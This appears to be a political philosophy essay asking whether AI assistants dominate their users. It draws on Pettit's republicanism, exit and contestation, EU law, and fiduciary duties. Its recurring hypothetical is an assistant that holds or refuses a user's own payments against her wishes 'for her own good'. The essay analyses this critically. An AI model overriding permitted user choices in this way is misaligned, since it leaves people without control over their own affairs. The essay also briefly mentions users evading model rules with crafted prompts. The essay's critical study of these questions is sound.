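AI companies put some of these arrangements in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with more authority. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide that links to the December 2025 edition, lists the levels from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user. "Developer" here means a business that builds its own product on the model, and OpenAI, which trained the model, ranks above it.

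OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a fairly small set of hard rules, which neither users nor businesses can override, from a larger set of defaults. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard rule wins. If she asks the model to "roast" her, her request generally outranks the default policy against abuse. For a user, the order works out like this:

| Instruction | Who gives it | Can the user change it? |
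|---|---|---|
| A hard rule, such as refusing to help with a bomb | OpenAI | No |
| An instruction for one product, such as a bank telling its assistant to discuss only banking | The business deploying the model | No, if her request conflicts with it |
| A request in the conversation, such as asking for a roast | The user | Yes |
| A default, such as the policy against abuse | OpenAI | Yes, unless a hard rule or the business prevents it |

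She also can't change the order itself, or keep a model that the company decides to retire, as GPT-4o's users discovered.

The hard rules alone needn't worry a republican much. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey users and businesses except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer, and making bombs is not a basic liberty. A republican should worry more about who can add to those categories. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, observed of an earlier edition that whoever occupies the top level can change the other rules. OpenAI could therefore turn a default into a hard rule without asking users, and it revised the document again in August 2026. A user's authority over the defaults is useful, but because OpenAI can remove it, it is latitude rather than freedom in Pettit's terms.

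Some users get around the rules with cleverly worded prompts. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) noted in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that the techniques for keeping models within their rules could not withstand deliberate attacks, although they constrained most ordinary users well enough. But a user who finds a gap in the rules is like a slave who can slip through a gap in the fence until the owner mends it.

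### Agreeing to a master

Consent can help make a power legitimate without giving the person who consented any say in how its holder uses it. An employee who freely signs a contract that lets his boss dismiss him at will still depends on the boss's goodwill. Ana, similarly, accepted terms that let her assistant hold payments. A defender could say that this makes the assistant's power an expression of her own will, but she agreed once, and the power lasts as long as she uses the assistant.

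Pettit's theory does allow for a different kind of agreement, in which the hindrance stays subject to the person's own will. For example, a drinker can have a friend keep the key to the drinks cupboard and return it only at a day's notice. According to Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017), a republican defence of markets, such an arrangement requires the drinker to say what he wants and the friend to be competent, for example at hiding the key, and willing to do the job faithfully.

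It is harder to say whether a user is free when she has asked her assistant in advance to ignore her later objections. Suppose Ana, who used to gamble, tells her assistant to block every payment to a betting site, even if she later asks it to let one through. If she can cancel the rule with a day's notice, the assistant has nothing to decide, and her own instruction binds her for one night.

Suppose she locks the rule for five years. The assistant still has nothing to decide, so it isn't imposing a will of its own. But the Ana who made the rule now governs an older Ana, who may have changed her mind for good reasons. Saying that the hindrance is subject to her own will doesn't settle which Ana's will counts. The notice period in the cupboard example avoids this problem, because the drinker's change of mind takes effect if it lasts a day. The longer lock also carries a practical danger if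 the developer can lift it whenever it sees fit, because Ana then needs the developer's permission to change her own rule.

The worst version is an open-ended request. Ana tells the assistant that for the next five years it should stop any purchase she will regret and ignore her protests. She wrote the instruction, but it lets the assistant decide which purchases to stop, and she can't withdraw it. The assistant is therefore her benevolent master until the five years end.

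Cancellation must also work without the assistant's approval. If Ana told it to ignore her whenever she was "not herself", it would have to judge whether a cancellation was a considered decision or a relapse, which would give it back the discretion that a fixed rule had taken away. A waiting period avoids this because it ends regardless of what the assistant thinks of her reasons.

### Running the assistant oneself

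An assistant that runs on Ana's own computer could give her stronger control than any settings menu. Once she has a copy of the model, its developer can't remotely retire that copy or rewrite its instructions. If the developer released a worse model next year, she could decline to install it.

Kapoor and colleagues make a broader proposal along these lines, for "agent advocates" that the user controls and that act only for her. They contrast these with "platform agents", which a company controls and designs to serve its own interests. They expect platform agents to dominate by default, because the large platforms already have the users and the data. An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could deal with shops on her behalf, collect her feeds from several social networks in one place, and block attempts to track her.

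Part of the argument for agent advocates is the republican claim that people who depend on a self-interested go-between to deal with one another are subject to its arbitrary power, while people with loyal representatives are not. But the benevolent master objection is about an assistant that already has no interests except its user's, so loyalty can't remove the domination. If an agent advocate held Ana's payments for her own good and she couldn't release them, it would be her master. Running it on a computer in her kitchen would free her only from the developer. User control is the more important part of the proposal, and it has to include the power to change the agent's instructions, overrule it and switch it off.

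Even with that control, she would depend on other people. The model got its dispositions from whoever trained it, and she probably couldn't retrain it. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few users will build their own agents and that small companies will do it for them. But they recognise that such a company could later switch to building platform agents, and that researchers are far from being able to guarantee an agent's loyalty to its user.

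The models that agents run on are another weak point. Kapoor and colleagues think agents built on a closed model, which users can reach only through its owner, are too vulnerable to a change in the owner's strategy. They prefer open models, which anyone can download and run, but expect that some licences will forbid uses that take revenue from the company that made the model. They therefore want public investment in open models and rules to stop platforms from shutting out users' agents.

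In 2025 they expected that running a good enough model on a user's own device would be technically infeasible for some time, so they called for affordable computing power too. Models and devices are changing quickly, so this forecast may not hold for long. If the state supplied the models or the computing power, republicans would also have to ask who controlled the state.

### Taylor's case for leaving

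Users who don't run their own models may still be able to switch companies. Taylor thinks republicans have neglected this remedy. They usually respond to private power with regulation, or with "voice", a say through unions, works councils or votes. Taylor would rather make it easier to leave. A wife is safer from an abusive husband if she can divorce him and find work, and an employer has reason to restrain a bullying foreman if good workers have other offers. The threat of leaving may be enough to protect people, and it can also make the powerful listen to complaints. Taylor finds the same idea in Adam Smith, who wrote that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to them all but not "absolutely dependent" on any of them.

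Taylor's argument is strongest for a perfectly competitive market, where there are many firms and workers can move between them without expense or difficulty. An employer who paid less than the going rate would lose his workers at once, so employers in such a market have no discretion over wages. Taylor quotes Pettit's own remark that in a well-functioning labour market nobody would be at the mercy of a particular master.

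Few markets are like this. Taylor argues that exit works only if the law allows people to leave, they can afford to, and the potential abuser loses something when they do. He wants the state to help by breaking up cartels, paying for people to relocate and providing a basic income. He is more wary of having officials supervise private relationships, because officials with discretion can become masters too.

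An assistant could easily meet the legal condition and still fail the cost condition. If Ana is one of a million subscribers who each pay £20 a month, the developer loses 0.0001% of its subscription income when she leaves. It will notice only if many others leave too.

Exit may also come too late. It punishes the company, but it doesn't release a payment the assistant is holding. If the assistant wrongly holds Ana's deposit on a flat overnight and she cancels her subscription in the morning, somebody else may already have the flat.

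A further limit on the power to leave is that some users will want an assistant they can't leave immediately. One of Taylor's own examples shows why. He imagines that the drinker, instead of relying on a friend, could choose among many firms selling "commitment services" at different prices, and could leave any firm that was incompetent or unmotivated. But if the drinker could leave at any moment, he could do so at ten in the evening and get his key back. The service therefore has to delay his exit until the temptation has passed.

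### Changing masters

Spitz (2017) rejects Taylor's approach in *Les impasses du républicanisme de marché*. He argues that private power is necessarily arbitrary because it depends only on a particular person's or company's will, whereas rules and procedures for contesting decisions can make public power non-arbitrary. On this view, Ana's freedom to choose a developer doesn't change the kind of power each developer has. A slave who could pick a new master every January would be better off than other slaves, and masters might compete to be kind, but he would still be in some master's power all year.

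Taylor could reply that this slave is unfree because he has to wait until January. If he could leave at any hour without losing anything, and work for any of a hundred employers or for none, nobody could make him do much against his will, and it would be odd to call him a slave. The disagreement about assistants is therefore partly about how long it takes to leave and how much the user loses by leaving.

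Users who leave can also weaken the position of those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman, on whom both writers draw, observed that the people best able to complain are often the first to go. If the most technically skilled users moved to models on their own computers, developers would hear fewer well-informed complaints. Taylor accepts that this happens when only the better-off can leave, and concludes that governments should make leaving easier for everyone else. Spitz answers with another point from Hirschman, that people won't bother to complain if nothing makes leaving hard.

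The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh, another critic Taylor discusses, argues that the cost of finding a new job and the risk of poverty keep workers in their jobs. He concludes that workers also need a way to object without leaving.

### What it costs to leave

Ana may be able to cancel her subscription in a minute, but a new assistant will have to learn about her from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues expect general-purpose assistants to be harder to leave than websites, because an assistant that has learned about its user for years can serve her much better than a new one. They pointed out in 2025 that ChatGPT could already refer to all of a user's past conversations, and that Google's Gemini could draw on a user's search history. They also warned that companies may design their systems to work best with their own agents. Their prediction is plausible, but they infer it from how the products work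 and don't measure how many users stay for these reasons.

This cost gives a developer power, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Ana would need ten hours to give a new assistant the information the old one has, and she values her time at £15 an hour. Leaving would cost her £150. If she looks one year ahead, the developer could make the service up to £12.50 a month worse, in price or quality, before leaving was worthwhile. If she would need 30 hours after three years, the limit would rise to £37.50 a month.

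A benevolent developer might never take advantage of this. Taylor describes the same situation in a town with only one employer. The employer can keep wages low, and if he pays more than he has to, Taylor calls the extra "a kind of discretionary charity". Users who could hardly leave receive the same sort of charity when a kind developer treats them well.

Data portability, the ability to move one's data between companies, would reduce the developer's power. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore how existing portability rules could apply to agents from the outset. Ana could then export her past conversations and her lists of prescriptions and payees. If this cut the ten hours to two, leaving would cost her £30, and the developer's leeway would fall to £2.50 a month. But she might not be able to export everything the assistant had learned from experience, such as how to tell when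 she is joking, in a form another assistant could use.

When a developer retires a model, its users have to get used to a new one even if they stay. OpenAI's notice periods have ranged from none to 90 days. Since users have to adapt either way, leaving becomes relatively more attractive. But if the retired model is closed, no rival can offer it, so they can't keep using it by leaving.

### Rivals with the same rules

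Even free and instant switching helps only if the alternatives differ. Suppose five companies offer assistants, and all five hold large payments to new recipients overnight. Ana can't escape the rule by switching companies. Taylor describes a similar problem for nurses in cities with few hospitals. The hospitals practise what they call "wage standardization", so a nurse who changes jobs may find the same low pay. He treats this as collusion, whether or not the hospitals have an explicit agreement, and thinks it may justify antitrust action.

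Whether the five companies dominate Ana together depends on why their rules match. If parliament requires the overnight hold, she shares control of the rule with other citizens. If each company adopted it separately because most customers like it, the companies have no joint power over her, though each may still have power over her on its own. The companies may also have built their products on the same model, and then switching companies would not free her from the developer that trained it.

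A more worrying case resembles an example in Pettit's 2026 paper, in which someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer as a group if each knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to get out. Assistant companies would be in a similar position if each could close a user's account knowing that the others would turn her away too, perhaps because they shared a list of banned users. Taylor quotes a passage in which Pettit says that many nineteenth-century employers could blacklist a worker in this way.

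The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, whom Spitz cites, calls domination systemic when every way out of one dominating relationship leads into another. He thinks only voice can reduce it. According to Spitz, Taylor doubts that voice would work either, since the powerful have little reason to listen to people with nowhere else to go.

Taylor supports a basic income, which would let workers leave the labour market altogether. The equivalent for Ana would be a way to manage her money without any assistant. Her bank could let her make payments herself, online or at a counter, without charging much more. She would then have an alternative even if all five companies had the same rules, provided she still remembered how to manage her own bills.

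## Can a right to contest the assistant's decisions make its power acceptable?

Suppose Ana can't overrule her assistant, and every rival assistant works the same way. If it holds one of her payments, she might still be able to appeal to someone else and get the payment released. In *Republicanism*, Pettit wrote that a decision need not be arbitrary if the people it affects can "more or less effectively contest" it when it doesn't answer to their interests or ideas. Contestability is this effective ability to challenge a decision and have it reversed.

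Pettit developed the idea for governments, arguing in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) that democracy needs a contestatory side as well as an electoral one. He observed that few of us would happily call a regime democratic if it had no viable opposition or independent judiciary, however good its elections were. His 2026 paper describes individuals and groups contesting the state's actions in the courts, in the media and in the streets. A developer doesn't hold elections, so contestation would have to play a larger part in making its power acceptable.

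A right to contest a decision is weaker than a right to make it. Ana can't release the payment herself, but she can have someone other than the assistant decide. This may not give her enough control to satisfy the control account, but Lovett and Pettit explain that some republicans would accept control by people who make common cause with her.

Sparrow held that power must be "hostage to reason", so he wanted people to be able to stop a government that failed to convince them. An assistant built on a language model could easily produce reasons for a hold, but if nobody could lift the hold, Ana would be no freer than before.

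### What a real challenge requires

Suppose Ana sends a £900 deposit for a flat on a Friday afternoon, and her assistant holds it. The letting agent will offer the flat to someone else on Monday. She needs five things to challenge the hold:

- Notice. She has to find out on Friday that the assistant has held the deposit. If she hears about it from the letting agent on Monday, she has already lost the flat.
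- Reasons. "You may regret this payment" gives her nothing to answer. If the assistant says that the rent would take 60% of her income, she can reply that her sister will be paying half.
- An independent judge. If the assistant reviews its own prediction, it will probably repeat it. A reviewer whom the developer can dismiss may also be reluctant to find against the developer.
- A remedy. The judge must be able to release the deposit in time, and the assistant must have to comply. An apology won't get her the flat, though compensation might help if the release comes too late.
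- A bearable cost. If a challenge takes ten hours or costs £200, she will let most wrong decisions stand. The same is true if she has reason to fear that the developer will close her account for complaining.

If any of these is missing, a mistaken hold can stand simply because the assistant placed it, and the payment again depends on the assistant's will.

### Existing rights of appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal when the company suspends or closes their account, but each company decides those appeals itself. Someone who objects to a single refusal or recommendation can argue with the assistant, rate the answer or write to customer support, but none of these obliges the company to reconsider.

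The European Union has three relevant laws, so assume that Ana lives there. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It restricts a company's use of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company may make such decisions about Ana if a contract requires them or she has explicitly consented, but it must then let her give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22 isn't limited to particular products, so it can apply to a consumer assistant. A hold that makes Ana lose a flat would probably be significant enough, but a delayed takeaway order wouldn't.

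The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has more detailed rules on complaints. They cover online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, that store what users post and spread it to the public. Most small companies are exempt. If a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give reasons, and the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. The user can also go to a certified dispute body outside the company, although its decisions aren't binding. Ana's dealings with her assistant are private, so these rules probably don't cover them.

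Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on certain systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applications. An assistant that manages someone's own payments isn't on the list, though the right could apply if a bank used an assistant's output to refuse that person a loan. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed the high-risk duties for listed systems to December 2027, and Article 86 will probably have little effect before then.

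Measured against the five conditions, the arrangements look like this:

| | Notice | Reasons | Independent judge | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers' appeals** | Yes, since the account stops working | As much as the company chooses to give | No | The company can restore the account | Free |
| **GDPR, Article 22** | A general notice that the company makes such decisions | Information about the logic involved | A person at the company; then a regulator or court | Reconsideration; a regulator or court can order more | Free, except in court |
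| **Digital Services Act** | Yes, for each restriction | Yes | A certified outside body or a court | Reversal, if the platform agrees or a court orders it | Free or nominal, except in court |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | Yes, under a separate duty | Yes, including the system's role in the decision | None under this article | Only the explanation | No rule on charges |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it covers a different kind of service. Its process would also be too slow for Ana, because a dispute body normally has up to 90 days to decide.

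### Assistants designed for challenge

Some researchers want to build contestability into AI systems from the start. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws a set of features from earlier research, including safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that people can use while the system is working, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system.

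Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think that automation could reduce domination, but they also make this depend on people being able to contest its decisions. According to Hamilton, they require that a bank's officials be "under the equal influence of citizens", so that customers can challenge the decisions of its lending algorithm. On this view, a complaints button isn't enough if the people who handle the complaints aren't accountable to anyone outside the bank.

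The most important design decision for Ana's assistant may be whether her payment stays on hold while someone considers her challenge. If it does, she could win the appeal too late for the payment to serve its purpose. Letting the payment go through unless the assistant persuades an independent reviewer to stop it would protect her freedom better, but it would expose her to fraud, since she can't get money back from a swindler. A developer could let payments through by default and allow a short hold only where there is evidence of fraud.

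People can also have a right to appeal and still feel just as powerless. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of appealing social media moderation decisions. None of them made users see the decisions as fairer or feel more in control than users who had no appeal. Republicans care more about the power people have than how they feel about it, so this doesn't show that the appeals were useless. But some users objected to automated moderation itself, or to the aims behind it, which an appeal against one decision can't change.

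### Choices too small to contest

Ana would easily notice a held deposit, but her assistant also makes choices that are harder to notice, such as which of three emails to mention first, which hotels to leave off a list and how to summarise a letter from the tax office. Suppose it makes 50 such choices a day, or 18,250 a year. Checking each one for a minute would take her about 304 hours. Few of these choices would be worth a complaint, even if together they determined which hotels she stayed in and whose emails she answered. She also wouldn't find out about the most important ones, since the list wouldn't show which hotels the assistant had left out.

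Checking a random sample of choices would help. If one choice in 200 misleads Ana and she checks 1% of the year's choices, or about 183, she would have a 60% chance of including at least one misleading choice, though she might not recognise it. A regulator that examined 10,000 choices from many users would expect to find 50 misleading ones at the same rate, and could compare each list with the options the assistant had left out. That could reveal a pattern, such as an assistant regularly hiding cheap hotels from people it thought needed more comfort. Contestation would then depend more on the regulator or a consumer group than on Ana.

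Organised groups also matter in republican theories of the state. *Political Parties and Republican Democracy* argues that parties are essential to effective contestation and also help people form their interests. Users have no obvious equivalent, though a consumer association could collect complaints too small to pursue separately and help users see what they have in common.

### Complaining with the assistant's help

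Ana might well ask the assistant to draft her complaint about the deposit, since it has the records and writes better letters than she does. But it would then be acting for both sides. It could leave out her best argument or make the hold sound reasonable, and she might not notice.

The assistant's concern for the user's welfare makes her right to contest its decisions less effective in one respect. If the assistant predicts that a dispute will upset her and probably fail, it has a reason to talk her out of complaining, and both predictions may be right. An assistant that cared only about its developer's profits would be easier to distrust. People who find it hardest to write a complaint themselves, for example because of a disability, may depend most on the assistant and benefit least from a formal right to challenge it.

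Ana could use another company's assistant, or ask a friend or an advice service. Any of them would need an accurate record of what happened, so someone other than the developer should keep one. Her bank could do this for payments.

### Who contests the rules?

Suppose the assistant's rules require it to hold every payment of more than £500 to a new recipient until Tuesday. Ana appeals, and an honest and independent judge finds that the assistant applied the rule correctly. She has had a fair hearing but still loses the flat, because her real complaint is about the rule rather than how it was applied.

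Pettit distinguishes three powers by which a state could dominate its citizens, and a developer could have versions of all three. Corralling power keeps people inside the state's territory, much as the difficulty of leaving keeps users with an assistant. Discriminatory power lets a state treat like cases differently. Discretionary power lets it impose whatever general laws it likes, even if it applies them equally to everyone. Pettit would limit discriminatory power through the rule of law and independent courts, but he thinks limiting discretionary power also requires elections and the freedom to contest government policy. An appeals body for Ana's assistant would therefore limit the developer's power to discriminate but do little to limit its power to write the rules.

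People will still disagree about the rules, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck" test for the system that makes them. If the state decides to build a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think this was just tough luck, meaning that the system would have made the same decision even if nobody in authority had been hostile or indifferent to her.

The test applies to a system of control that people share in more or less equally. If the developer wrote the £500 rule alone, Ana didn't lose under such a system, so a benevolent developer doesn't pass just because it isn't hostile to her. She has only its good intentions to rely on. Pettit calls his remarks about shared systems of control sketchy, and means them only to show that popular control is a coherent idea.

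### Simpson's three masters

A developer's users could share control of the rules by electing a board that had to approve every change. But Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that collective control recreates the domination it is supposed to prevent. To be free from domination by the state, citizens must be able to resist it together, by revolution if all else fails. If they are strong enough to do that, they are also strong enough to gang up on any one of them, so each citizen is dominated either by the state or by the other citizens.

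Simpson supports this with a story about three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse out of kindness, the slave depends on the goodwill of both. Simpson then supposes that all three are kind. Two of them would now have to change their minds to put the slave in danger, but he still has reason to keep them happy, and only their own wills restrain them. Simpson thinks that if one kindly master dominates a slave, so do three who have never discussed acting together.

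Republicans might answer that people have no joint power until they organise. Simpson replies with the example of holidaymakers who could rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain. They have this power before anyone links arms. The people's power to overthrow a government exists in the same way, so if republicans deny that unorganised groups have such powers, they must give up popular control.

Equal votes don't solve the problem either. When a gang turns on one of its members, he doesn't control what happens to him, even if he had as much influence on the gang as everyone else.

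Simpson concludes that freedom has to rely partly on other people's civic virtue. He therefore rejects Pettit's requirement of external control, and holds that people who restrain themselves well enough don't threaten anyone's freedom. His view would remove the main support for the benevolent master objection, because an assistant's good character could count as protection. It wouldn't show that any particular assistant has a good character.

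### Replies to Simpson

Lovett and Pettit answer that a group needs more than strength to have a joint power. Its members must be able to know that they share a wish to act, and they must have a strategy for acting on it. In Lovett and Pettit's example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her together. But even if two of them wanted to, neither would know that the other did too, and each would take a serious risk by asking. The two could become a dangerous team, but as things are they can't attack her together.

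Citizens can meet these conditions when they resist a government, because they know that others will back a protest and civic groups are ready to organise one. Lovett and Pettit think that the same habits make it harder to gang up on an individual, since others would condemn anyone who proposed it. They concede that three masters might find it very easy to join forces, in which case the slave has good reason to be afraid. They attribute that fear to the probability that the masters will acquire a power they don't yet have, a distinction that seems to matter little to the slave.

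In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) make a similar reply with game theory. In their model, one person interferes with another if the value he places on stopping her, *v*, exceeds the cost to him, *c*. A single master who cares enough will therefore act. A group has the power to interfere only if its members would coordinate when each cared enough about the shared aim, and most groups wouldn't.

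For example, suppose an attack needs two people, and each values its success at 10 but loses 1 by taking part. Each gains 9 if both act, but someone who acts alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. Someone who expects the other not to take part will therefore not take part either, even if success would be worth 1,000 to him.

Simpson's *Freedom and Trust* (2019) is a rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit. Pettit's latest reply, in his 2026 paper, is that the people are a plan-taking team, like life-savers on a beach. On his account, the people can vote a government out or take it to court, as the constitution provides, but they can't make new plans to interfere with whomever they like.

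These replies depend on how hard it is to coordinate, and software could make coordination very easy. Suppose a million users could change the assistant's rules by voting in an app. They would all know about the vote and have a ready strategy for imposing their will, so they would meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions. If the app let them vote on anything, 600,000 of them could vote to close Ana's account.

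The developer could follow Pettit's reply and limit the agenda to general rules, so that users could vote on how long holds last but not on what happens to Ana. A general rule can still mainly affect a few people, as a ban on payments to a small religious group would. Pettit criticises Kolodny's formal standard of equal influence for a related reason, which is that members of a permanent minority could meet it and still lose every vote. Ana would therefore need rights that the other users couldn't vote away, and a court to enforce them.

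Users could also leave fewer questions to a vote. They may have to decide together when to retire a model they all share, but Ana could control her own payments without a vote.

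## Would duties like those of doctors, lawyers and trustees remove the domination?

Doctors, lawyers and trustees also have power over people who know much less than they do, yet few of their patients and clients would call them masters. One reason may be that the law treats them as fiduciaries, people who must use entrusted power loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Several scholars want AI developers to have similar duties. Ana's developer would then owe her loyalty at all times, as well as a hearing after her assistant had held a payment.

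### How fiduciary law works

Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, define a fiduciary as someone with discretion, power or authority over the legal and practical interests of another person, the beneficiary. The beneficiary often can't check the fiduciary's work. A woman who asks a lawyer to settle her injury claim may never learn that he could have got her twice as much.

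*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two common justifications for fiduciary duties. Most legal scholars start from the beneficiary's vulnerability, since she has entrusted her body, money or secrets to someone else. Economically minded scholars start from the contract. No contract can specify what an expert should do in every situation, so the duties supply the terms that the two sides would have agreed on if bargaining cost nothing. Republicans will prefer the first justification because it starts from the expert's power over the beneficiary.

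The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to put the beneficiary's interests before her own and anyone else's. The duty of care requires her to be competent and well informed. In many American states, for example, a trustee must invest as a prudent investor would. A trustee who invests carefully can lose money without breaching this duty.

Two strict rules support the duty of loyalty. The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to act without authorisation where her own interests or her duties to others conflict with the beneficiary's interests. The no-profit rule requires her to give up any unauthorised profit from her position. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture from which she personally profits, which breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds.

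The remedies are strict too. Criddle's *Liberty in Loyalty* (2017) lists rescission, the constructive trust and disgorgement. Rescission undoes a transaction, a constructive trust treats property the fiduciary has gained as the beneficiary's, and disgorgement takes away the fiduciary's profit even if nobody lost money. If Ana's developer were a fiduciary and secretly took £40 from an insurer for each policy its assistant bought, Ana could claim the £40 even if the policy was the best one for her. If a million users were in her position, the developer would have to give up £40 million.

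### Three professions compared

Fiduciaries differ in how far they must do as they are told. The details vary by country and by type of case, but in England and the United States the usual arrangements are roughly these:

| | Doctor | Lawyer | Trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goals** | The patient decides what matters to her; the doctor proposes treatments | The client sets the objectives; the lawyer has more say over how to pursue them | Whoever created the trust, through its terms; the trustee judges how to carry them out |
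| **When consent is necessary** | Before treatment, except in some emergencies | For major decisions, such as settling a claim or pleading guilty | Not for ordinary decisions, though a beneficiary's informed consent can excuse a conflict of interest |
| **Who can dismiss whom** | The patient can leave at any time; the doctor can usually end the relationship with reasonable notice | The client can dismiss the lawyer at any time; the lawyer can withdraw for certain reasons, sometimes only with a court's permission | A single beneficiary usually can't dismiss the trustee, but a court can; the trustee can resign |
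| **Who enforces the duty** | Licensing bodies, and courts if the patient sues | Professional regulators, and courts if the client sues | Courts, usually after a beneficiary sues |

If a woman leaves money in trust for her adult son's housing and education, and he asks the trustee for £20,000 to buy a motorcycle, the trustee can refuse, however much the son protests. A lawyer whose client wants to turn down a generous settlement can argue with him, but can't accept the offer against his wishes. A doctor can't treat a competent adult who refuses, though she can decline to prescribe a drug he asks for.

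The same choice arises in theories of government. Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, in *Fiduciary Government*, explain that if officials are like agents, they should follow their principals' present instructions, whereas if they are like trustees, they may rely more on their own judgement of people's interests. Benthall and Shekman describe a similar division between "obedience" and "best-interests" models of loyalty. Some privacy scholars prefer the best-interests model for digital services because users can't foresee all the consequences of their instructions. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

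The best-interests model looks harmless in this example because the user loses very little while the provider waits, but it could also justify Ana's assistant in withholding her deposit on a motorcycle. An assistant modelled on a lawyer would warn her and then send the money. One modelled on a doctor might decline to arrange the purchase but leave her free to pay in another way. One modelled on a trustee could refuse to release the money. If the law required developers to act in users' best interests and included no other requirements, an assistant that predicted serious regret might breach its duty by letting the payment through, in which case the law would require the power that republicans object to.

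People can also put their own money in trust and keep the power to revoke the trust. If Ana had that power, her trustee would be like the friend who keeps the key to the drinks cupboard, because he would have discretion only as long as she allowed it.

### Information fiduciaries

The constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin wants to extend fiduciary duties to companies that hold people's data. In a 2014 post on his blog, Balkinization, he contrasted an "information fiduciary" with a stranger who deals with users at arm's length. The stranger owes users only what the contract promises, and can reserve the right to change the contract. An information fiduciary would have a duty not to use users' data against their interests, even if it had never promised this.

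Balkin argues that large online businesses already resemble older fiduciaries because people can hardly do without them, and because the companies hold information that could harm users and can monitor users far more easily than users can monitor them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a related duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). A company would have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to it, but only to the extent of that exposure. An assistant that read Ana's messages and paid her bills would therefore owe her much more than a weather app that knew only her location.

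The best-known critics, Lina Khan and David Pozen, accept in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the law should restrain online platforms, but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right way to do it. In *Symposium*, a short summary of their case, they concentrate on Facebook. They argue that its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders as long as advertisers pay for the service. They also argue that doctors and lawyers need sensitive information to do their jobs, whereas Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to connect them with their friends.

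American corporate law directs boards to serve their own company's shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware case, a plaintiff argued that Meta's directors should manage the company for investors who also held shares in many other firms. The directors replied that the law required them to focus on Meta's own value, and the court dismissed the claim. If directors don't have to consider their shareholders' other investments, they probably don't owe loyalty to users unless a new law requires it.

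But a new law could create that duty. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) replies that corporate law would require directors to comply with duties to users, as it does with other laws. He also points to asset management, where fiduciary law has coped with firms' strong self-interest. His reply seems right about what directors could lawfully do, but it doesn't help users who have no such law to rely on. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue that American directors already have a duty to look after their company's use of data, but they owe it to the company, not to the people whose data it uses.

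Khan and Pozen's other objection is more damaging to the republican case for fiduciary duties. They trace many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance, and fear that the fiduciary idea will encourage "an enervating complacency" about that structural power. A loyal assistant with no rivals would still have great power over its users. Legislators could impose fiduciary duties and also make it easier for users to leave, but Khan and Pozen worry that legislators would settle for the duties.

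### Building a loyal assistant

Benthall and Shekman turn fiduciary law into a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems. It has six steps, which for Ana's assistant might go like this:

- Context. The assistant manages household payments, so its designer looks at the purposes, roles and rules of that activity.
- Identification. The designer decides whom the assistant serves. Here it is Ana, and not the shops she pays.
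- Assessment. The designer works out what Ana's interests are in this context. Her past behaviour is an imperfect guide, because people may want a fiduciary exactly where they don't act in their own interests.
- Aggregation. If the assistant serves many people, the designer decides how to weigh their interests against one another. Impartiality doesn't require equal treatment, but it rules out favouritism and self-interest.
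- Loyalty. The designer checks that the assistant pursues the interests identified earlier.
- Care. The designer checks that it is as prudent as this kind of work demands.

This approach requires more than consent, because a system that learns to maximise clicks may also learn how to get people to agree to things they don't understand. This protects Ana from a manipulative menu. But the assistant has to assess her interests before it can serve them loyally, so it could be perfectly loyal to a picture of her interests that she would reject. Benthall and Shekman suggest that legal standards of what a reasonable person would want could supplement the data. That may not help if Ana has unusual tastes, since a reasonable person might never buy a motorcycle at 60.

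More recent proposals deal with assistants that act for their users. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user gets her goods and may never suspect anything. Under agency law, the branch of fiduciary law about people who act for others, she has still been harmed, because she hasn't had the full benefit of the agent's work. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares chatbots to physicians, whose patients depend on expertise they don't have, and proposes designing chatbots as digital fiduciaries.

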